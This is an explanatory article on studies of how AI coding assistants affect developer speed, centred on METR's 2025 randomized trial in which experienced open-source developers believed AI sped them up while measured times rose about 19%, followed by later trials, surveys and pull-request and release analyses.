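More experienced people don't always rate AI help lower. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* summarizes research in which novices often struggled to interpret automated repair suggestions, while more experienced learners found them more useful. In the error-message experiment, the higher-skill group also preferred the short rewrites to Python's own messages. That preference was reasonable if the rewrites were correct, and Moraru and colleagues did not deliberately include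 misleading ones. They could have tested whether skill protects people from a convincing mistake by giving some participants a clear, friendly message that identified the wrong line as the source of the error.

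## The 2025 trial in which developers felt faster and were slower

Developers who know a project well should be good at catching an AI assistant's mistakes in it, but checking takes time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized controlled trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to save them time and afterwards believed it had, but the tasks took longer when they could use it.

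### How the trial worked

On average, the developers had spent five years on their projects and made about 1,500 changes to them. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and included the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell.

Each developer listed work that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split larger jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin to assign each task to one of those conditions, so nobody could choose easier tasks for either. They used a different random method for 25 early tasks.

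One task was to fix a JavaScript function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the function counted each extra exclamation mark as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. After a coin flip determined that the developer would work without AI, the developer finished in 24 minutes.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. On the other tasks, they had to switch off all generative AI, including autocomplete, but could still use search engines.

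The developers recorded their own working time, including time spent on any changes a reviewer later requested. Since they knew which tasks allowed AI, their expectations could have influenced these figures. For the tasks with screen recordings, the two measures were close, with a slowdown of 25% by the length of the recordings and 24% by the developers' own figures.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour. A reader commenting on *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a post by a participant, objected that hourly pay rewards people for taking longer. Others replied that this would matter only if it affected the tasks with AI more than the tasks without. The participant, whose pay went to an employer, reported having too much other work to drag out a task. Becker and colleagues had decided against a bonus per finished task because developers might have split up their tasks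 or lowered their standards. Hourly pay may still have made it easier to keep trying prompts that weren't working, which could happen only in the tasks with AI.

### The results in minutes

The table applies each percentage to a task that takes an hour without AI. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

| | Change in time | Time with AI allowed |
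|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The developers thought AI had saved them 12 minutes on such a task, when by the trial's estimate it had cost them 11.

The measured slowdown is the effect of being allowed to use AI. Developers didn't prompt a model at all in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks whose recordings the researchers labelled. The slowdown is also an average. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI, but four were faster. According to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025), Quentin Anthony was one of those four and cut his time by 38%.

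Such individual results are very uncertain because each developer completed only about 15 tasks. For the participant who wrote the post, the researchers calculated a range from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup.

### How carefully the developers checked

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's generations, according to usage data for 13 of the 16. After rejecting one, they either tried another prompt or gave up and undid the changes.

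In a survey at the end, they also described how they handled the AI code they had used:

| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Typically read every line | 75% (12 of 16) | Developers' own account |
| Often made major changes | 56% (9 of 16) | Developers' own account |
| Had to modify AI code | 100% | Developers' own account |
| Time spent reviewing and cleaning up AI output | about 9% | Recordings of 44 tasks |
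| Time spent waiting for AI output | about 4% | Recordings of 44 tasks |

Major changes meant deleting pieces of code, adding features or restructuring, as opposed to adjusting the formatting or removing comments.

For a 71-minute task, these shares would come to about six minutes of reviewing and three of waiting. The shares may not be typical of all the tasks, because the researchers labelled shorter recordings first.

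These developers seem to have been more careful than most participants in the experiments on reviewing, perhaps partly because another developer usually reviewed their code before it entered the project. Some of their objections also depended on knowing the project. One developer explained that a particular line has to stay for backward compatibility, but the model lacks the information about the code's data that would show this. A newcomer might well have let the model remove that line.

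None of these figures is a false acceptance rate, because nobody recorded which generations were wrong. Developers may have rejected working code because it broke the project's style rules, and even those who read every line may have accepted code with bugs.

The trial's closest measure of missed errors is the time developers spent making changes after a colleague's review. Lijo (2026) reanalyzed METR's public data in *Counting the Bandages* and found that this took 14.9 minutes per task with AI allowed and 9.7 without. The difference could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 0.6 minutes less with AI to 12.1 minutes more), and reviewers ask for changes for many reasons besides bugs.

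Careful checking also adds work when the AI is often wrong. Developers often read, tested and edited generated code before deciding to discard it. One spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve a problem, then undid everything and wrote the code himself.

### Explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They concluded that five probably contributed and six probably didn't, but they could not tell whether the other ten did. They warn that the trial was too small to test so many subgroups reliably.

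| Probable cause | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Developers expected too much from AI | They forecast a 24% saving and still believed in a 20% saving afterwards | Explains why they kept using AI, but not why it cost them time |
| They knew the projects very well | The slowdown was larger on familiar kinds of task and on those that needed little reference material | Moderate; the trial compared its own tasks, but only from the later half |
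| The projects were large and complex | Developers said that AI did worse in large files and on big changes | Weak; the trial had no small new projects for comparison |
| The AI was unreliable | Low acceptance, major rewriting, time spent on review | Good evidence of lost time, but not of how much of the slowdown it explains |
| The AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project | Developers' comments | Weak; based on their impressions |

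Familiarity would help explain why earlier experiments found large speedups. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, people wrote a very basic web server 56% faster with AI, and none of them had years of knowledge about the program that the AI lacked. Developers in METR's trial also praised AI for unfamiliar work. One, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain steps in saving or sharing code) for the first time, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. This is plausible, but on average the developers' estimates of how AI affected their speed were too favourable.

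Lack of practice may partly explain the slowdown, but this is unsettled. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and they were slowed down about as much as the others. The paper at first reported a speedup of roughly 25% for the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. A second developer then told the researchers that he had mistakenly understated his experience and had more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and adding his tasks reduced the speedup for this group to about zero, though two developers are too few to show whether long practice helps.

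The experiment may also have encouraged developers to use AI too much. Burckhardt, who took part, admits in *Using AI in the development of stdlib* that he may have been too eager to use it, partly because he wanted to learn Cursor. The trial's paper is inconsistent on whether this mattered. It reports in one passage that developers who used AI heavily or experimentally were slowed about as much as the rest, and in another that they were slowed more.

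The choice of tasks and people may have hidden some of AI's benefits. The participant who wrote the post held back large open-ended tasks and those that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Developers who depend on AI may also have declined to take part. But AI usually handles small, well-defined tasks best, so this selection could have made AI look either more or less helpful than it is.

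Developers may also have taken longer with AI because they did more work. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they had AI, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and the extra code wasn't necessarily useful. Those who said their tasks had grown with AI were actually slowed down less than the others.

The researchers had less evidence about the remaining unsettled explanations. Developers chose the order of their tasks, so they may have left the ones with AI for times when they were tired. They may have submitted poorer first versions or accepted slower work because it was easier. Waiting for the model may also have contributed to the slowdown. Cursor usually generated only a small amount of text per request, which may have contributed too, since models can do better when they generate more.

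The six explanations that the researchers considered unlikely were mostly possible faults in the experiment. Several checks gave results close to the original 19%:

| Check | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Only developers who finished all their assigned tasks | 21% |
| Leaving out the 25 early tasks | 20% |
| Extreme assumptions about missing review times | 14% to 23% |

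Developers also rarely used AI when it wasn't allowed. The researchers found AI use in three of 54 labelled recordings of those tasks. Most developers used some of the best models available at the time, so old models don't explain the slowdown either.

### How large the slowdown was

The 19% comes from a regression that takes the difficulty of each task into account:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

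Here T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the task was randomly assigned to allow AI and 0 if it wasn't, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The slowdown is e^β − 1, or 18.8% with β at about 0.172.

Because the regression uses logarithms, it compares geometric means. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. Suppose two tasks each take 60 minutes without AI, while with AI one takes 30 minutes and the other 120. The geometric mean is 60 minutes both with and without AI, so by this measure AI makes no difference. But the ordinary average rises from 60 minutes to 75, a slowdown of 25%.

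Lijo calculated both summaries from METR's data, with and without the adjustment for difficulty. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Summary | Adjusted for difficulty | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 18.8% (−0.2 to 41.6) | 23.0% (0.8 to 50.0) |
| Ratio of average times | 24.0% (0.4 to 53.2) | 33.7% (8.7 to 64.4) |

The adjusted figures are better because the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be somewhat harder. Developers had forecast that, without AI, these tasks would take an average of 116 minutes and the others 106. The 23.0% figure is the geometric mean before correcting for this difference.

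The geometric mean (18.8%) measures the typical proportional change, while the ratio of averages (24.0%) measures the change in total hours, which a manager would probably care about more. An hour's work becomes 71 minutes by the first measure and 74 by the second. Lijo attributes the difference mainly to the greater spread of times with AI, as in the two-task example. There was little evidence that AI caused a larger proportional slowdown on longer tasks.

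METR's published interval for the 18.8% slowdown runs from 1.6% to 39.0%, which excludes zero, while Lijo's runs from −0.2% to 41.6%, which just includes zero. Lijo left out one developer at a time, repeated the analysis and used the variation among the 16 results to set the interval's width. This method suits a trial with few people. In Lijo's simulations with 16 workers, its intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, compared with 88% and 91% for two resampling methods. But the simulations tested the method on the ratio of averages, so they don't prove that it is the best choice for the geometric mean.

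The two intervals differ little in practice. Both are compatible with a slowdown of anywhere from almost nothing to about 40%, so it would be a mistake to treat one as proof of a slowdown and the other as proof of none.

Lijo is an independent researcher who prepared the paper with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude, which is a reason for some caution. However, the reanalysis reproduces METR's main figures exactly, and its code is public. Becker and colleagues had already reported the unadjusted 34%.

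### Why feeling faster is a separate finding

The slowdown is a difference between two sets of recorded times. The perception gap, which is the difference between recorded times and what developers believed, would remain even if the slowdown turned out to be due to chance. If AI made no difference, an hour's work would still take 60 minutes, and the developers' estimate of 48 minutes would be 12 minutes too low.

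The evidence that developers overestimated their speed is also stronger than the evidence that they were slower. On the regression's logarithmic scale, zero effect is about two standard errors below the measured slowdown, and a 20% saving is nearly five below it. The second comparison treats the developers' 20% estimate as exact, although it is an average of 16 people's answers. METR (2025) considered presenting the overestimate as the main result because the evidence for it was stronger. It kept the slowdown in the headline because it was confident in the measurement and thought that such a result should not be played down.

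The usual comparison of the three figures slightly understates the error in the forecast. The forecast saving of 24% is a ratio of average times, so it should be compared with the slowdown calculated the same way, which is 24.0%, not 18.8%.

The estimate afterwards is a cruder measure because each developer gave a single number for the whole study, such as 2 if AI had made them twice as fast. They gave it in exit interviews, between a day and about six weeks after their last task. Their answers therefore reflect their memory of weeks of work, which may differ from how fast they felt during a task.

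The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They were too optimistic about AI on nearly all tasks, but they had some idea of which tasks suited it better. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they forecast a saving of at least a third, and the slowdown grew as their forecasts became less optimistic. If this pattern holds up in a larger study, a developer could reserve AI for tasks where she expects a large saving.

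Experience alone would not easily correct the error. Suppose a developer does eight tasks with AI and seven without, and AI makes no difference to her speed. With times as variable as those in the trial, her tasks with AI could easily seem to take anywhere from half as long to nearly twice as long as those without, even after she allowed for their difficulty. She would learn very little from her records, so she would have to rely on her impressions.

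Nate Rush, one of the study's lead researchers, told IBM Think's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the work does not fully explain the gap between developers' impressions and their measured speed. Burckhardt, who had estimated a speedup of 20% to 30%, suggests that developers remember an agent building a working tool in seconds but easily forget the time spent correcting its small mistakes, because that time is spread out. During the trial, an agent wrote one code-checking rule for him almost entirely on the first attempt but tried repeatedly to write another without making progress.

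The recordings fit this explanation. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, which they could easily notice. They spent a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing, and were idle somewhat more often.

Some developers may also have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier. One said that tasks with AI felt like less effort, though another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests they valued it for something other than speed.

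A third possibility is that AI made many tasks a little faster and a few much slower. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the data can't show which tasks it sped up. Lijo calculates that AI could have sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks. If the true share was close to 82%, developers may have remembered the typical task correctly and given too little weight to the few that AI made much slower.

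### Visible reasoning and newer tools

The trial did not vary whether developers could see the model's reasoning. Developers used the thinking mode of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes it a reasoning model, in a quarter of the 44 labelled tasks with AI, but the paper doesn't report whether they read the reasoning. Comparing these tasks with the others would not show the effect of seeing the reasoning, because developers chose the model themselves and may have used the thinking mode for harder problems.

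A second coin flip, to show or hide the trace, would solve this problem but require a much larger trial. Lijo calculates that detecting a 10% difference in time would take about 1,350 tasks. At two hours each and $150 an hour, the developers' pay alone would be about $405,000. The researchers would also have to look for bugs in the finished code, since the trace might make developers faster by leading them to check less.

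Another limit is the age of the tools, since developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025. In the researchers' preliminary tests, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change to these projects but left out documentation or tests, or didn't meet style requirements. Better models would presumably leave developers less to fix.

The way people work with agents has changed too. Burckhardt says recording his screen and tracking his time on one task kept him in "supervision mode", watching the agent instead of doing something else. He has since switched to Claude Code and lets it work in the background while he attends a meeting or reviews a colleague's code. The trial's instructions allowed developers to work on several tasks at once, but timing each task separately gave them little reason to.

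The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to the effect of current tools. METR expected the perception gap to apply in more settings than the exact slowdown would, which seems reasonable because better code doesn't help developers measure their own time. But the trial tested only one setting, and METR (2026) considers the data from its later experiment too unreliable to show how much AI now changes developers' speed.

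## Measured and self-reported speed since the 2025 trial

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that tasks now seemed to take somewhat less time with AI, but that many developers no longer wanted to work without it, which probably biased the results. Other researchers have counted pull requests and software releases, and METR has asked people how much AI helps them. None of these studies varied what the AI told developers about its reasoning, so they can show how fast people work and how much code they review, but not what persuades them to accept it.

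### Ten returning developers and 47 new ones

Ten of the original 16 developers took part again. The 47 new developers came from a wider range of open-source projects, including some smaller and newer ones. The data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. As in 2025, developers submitted their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
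|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

By these estimates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take the returning developers 49 minutes with it and the new developers 58. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. The returning developers seem to have gone from a 19% slowdown to an 18% time saving, but the 19% figure from 2025 includes six people who did not come back.

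METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this on conversations with participants and calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

More people than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept random assignment of their tasks to be done with or without AI.

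These and other problems don't all push the estimate in the same direction:

| Problem | Likely effect on the estimated saving |
|---|---|
| Keen AI users decline to take part | Too small |
| Developers hold back tasks that suit AI | Too small |
| Developers abandon tasks when AI is forbidden | Too small, if they abandon the longest ones |
| Developers do other work while an agent runs | Depends on what they record |
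| The finished work differs in quality or documentation | Either way |

Agents have made it difficult to record how long a task takes. A developer might start an agent, spend 40 minutes on other work and then spend 20 checking the agent's work. Recording 60 minutes would count the other work as part of this task, while recording 20 would leave out a delay that may matter to whoever is waiting for the result.

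### What withheld tasks do to the estimate

Suppose a developer has these ten tasks on her list. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of task | Number | Each without AI | Each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixes in code she knows | 6 | 60 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Long, repetitive conversions | 4 | 120 minutes | 48 minutes |

All ten tasks would take 840 minutes without AI and 534 with it, which is 36% less time. If she submits only the small fixes, the trial will measure a 5% reduction. If she also submits two of the conversions, it will measure 27%. The coin flip makes the comparison fair for the tasks she submits, but the trial doesn't measure AI's effect on the others. Collecting more small fixes would only narrow the interval around 5%.

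Abandoning tasks after the coin flip causes a different problem, because the two conditions no longer contain similar work. Suppose she submits all ten tasks, and three fixes and two conversions fall into each condition. With AI she finishes all five, in an average of 53 minutes. Without AI she gives up on the conversions and finishes only the three fixes, which average 60 minutes. The saving now looks like 11%. Adjusting for each task's forecast length, as METR did in 2025, can correct much of this, but not the bias from tasks that people abandoned because the work was taking longer than forecast.

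In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much selection might matter. Tasks took 6% less time with AI across the whole sample, 12% less where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% less for the rest. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference, so the 12% may be too high. TFD also estimated a 20% time saving by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these would have shown savings near the top of the range in the data.

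That figure is a deliberately high estimate of the time saved, but the true saving could be higher. The missing tasks, such as the one that would take two hours with AI instead of 20, may be unlike any that developers submitted. However, METR believes selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias.

METR is considering several other study designs. One would assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none, which would prevent developers from withholding individual tasks but might lead even more people to refuse to join. Another would give everyone the same task.

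In summer 2024, Google timed engineers working with and without AI. For *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had 96 of the company's engineers write a service that logs messages from a fictional product, starting from ten files with 474 lines of code. Half could use AI features that completed code, adapted pasted code to its surroundings and wrote code from instructions. Those with AI took 96 minutes on average, and the others took 114.

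Paradis and colleagues estimated a time saving of 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more, after adjusting for differences such as seniority and daily hours of coding. The engineers didn't know the code beforehand, so the trial provides little evidence about work on familiar projects. The task also counted as complete once all tests passed, so engineers could have finished sooner by checking the code less. Because the tools are old, the result is now mostly of historical interest.

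### Three times as fast, but less than twice as valuable

Self-reported gains are much larger. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times.

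Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of her data, which would have taken much longer by hand but isn't very important to the project. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her usual analysis takes 40 hours a week without AI and 30 with it. She spends the other ten hours building a display that would have taken her 80 hours by hand, and she values it as much as 20 hours of her usual analysis.

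| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is the work she would have done anyway? | 40 ÷ 30 | 1.3 times |
| How much longer would this week's work have taken without AI? | (40 + 80) ÷ 40 | 3 times |
| How much more valuable is this week's work? | (40 + 20) ÷ 40 | 1.5 times |

All three answers are correct, so someone who reports a threefold gain may be right about everything she did last week, even if a trial would find a much smaller saving on the tasks she had already planned. METR suspects that people answer the second question when researchers want the answer to the third.

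The tasks developers withheld from the trial could hardly explain the whole difference. If they withheld as many tasks as they submitted, and the submitted tasks took 6% less time with AI, the withheld tasks would have to take 88% less time for AI to make the typical task three times as fast.

Some respondents probably also overestimated their gains. METR looked closely at seven who put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and judged both claims exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown, though that trial had different participants and measured time rather than value.

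METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they corrected for the overestimates in the 2025 trial, but they may have corrected too much, or their work may suit AI less well. Without a measurement of what they produced, their answers can't serve as a standard for other groups' answers.

### A company that set out to double its pull requests

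Employers often measure output by counting pull requests, which requires neither timing developers nor asking them how fast they worked. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The company put no limit on spending for Cursor and Claude Code. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

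In early 2025, active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 they opened 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

AI may not explain the whole increase, since other changes at the company could have raised everyone's output. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12% came when a developer first used AI, and the rest built up with use, though this second part is less certain because productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code. Two other methods, which compared developers only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these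 methods understate an effect that grows over time.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. However, larger pull requests don't prove that developers accomplished more, because an assistant may write more lines than a person would for the same purpose.

Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where the increase could be due to chance. This fits the slowdown METR found on large, mature projects. Seniority made no clear difference among engineers, though managers gained more.

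### Where review becomes the limit

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table applies the paper's percentages to every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
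| Not reviewed by another person | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviewing than before, but about nine times as many pull requests had no human reviewer. Automated reviews covered some of these and reached 84% of all pull requests, up from 19%. A growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment. Reviewers may still have read those changes closely, so this doesn't prove that reviews became careless. But the number of changes per reviewer doubled, which makes close reading harder.

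The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weak evidence about hidden faults, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. For example, an encryption function that omits its authentication tag could stay in a product unnoticed for years.

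When people reviewed code labelled as AI-written, it took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the end of the process than other code by the same authors. But in the open-source projects examined in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who had written little of a project's code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

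### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a published version of the program.

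| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A researcher who counted lines would conclude that AI had transformed programming, while one who counted releases would find a respectable improvement.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. This number describes how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, and 0.25 means not easily. For a single stage, with equal weights chosen here for illustration, the model becomes:

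output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

C is the amount of code and H is the human effort spent on it, both equal to 1 at the start. The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1 ÷ 0.25. If the code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

The pattern fits this account but doesn't prove it. Developers may now put more changes into each release, so counting releases would understate their progress. They may also adopt an agent just as they begin a busy period, although the researchers matched people on earlier activity to reduce this problem.

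App store data can help show whether the extra software reaches users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used them in the apps' first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

### Whether anyone has retested the perception gap

To test whether developers still overestimate their speed, researchers need to measure that speed and have the same developers estimate it. METR knows of only one study that did both, its own 2025 trial.

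| Study | What it measured | The same people's estimate of AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial | Time per task | Before and after the tasks |
| METR's second trial | Time per task | Before each task |
| Paradis and colleagues | Time on one set task | None reported |
| METR's survey | No independent measure | Speed and value |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests | None reported |
| Demirer and colleagues | Lines of code to releases | None reported |

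METR's newer work concerns AI companies. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (July 2026) used this figure to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, assuming each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree, and the gap between lines of code and releases on GitHub is a good reason to doubt that assumption.

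In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR treated the staff figures as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls that people had answered with little effort. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

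The 12 describes individual output and the 2 describes company progress, so the difference between them is not a new measurement of the perception gap. Even if individuals really did produce twelve times as much, the company could still have to wait for computing power or decisions. Outsiders also can't check METR's estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

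The second trial's data would allow a partial retest, since developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Researchers could compare forecast and measured time savings for the tasks developers submitted. They would still need to ask developers afterwards how much time they thought AI had saved, and the data would still lack the tasks where developers expected AI to help most.
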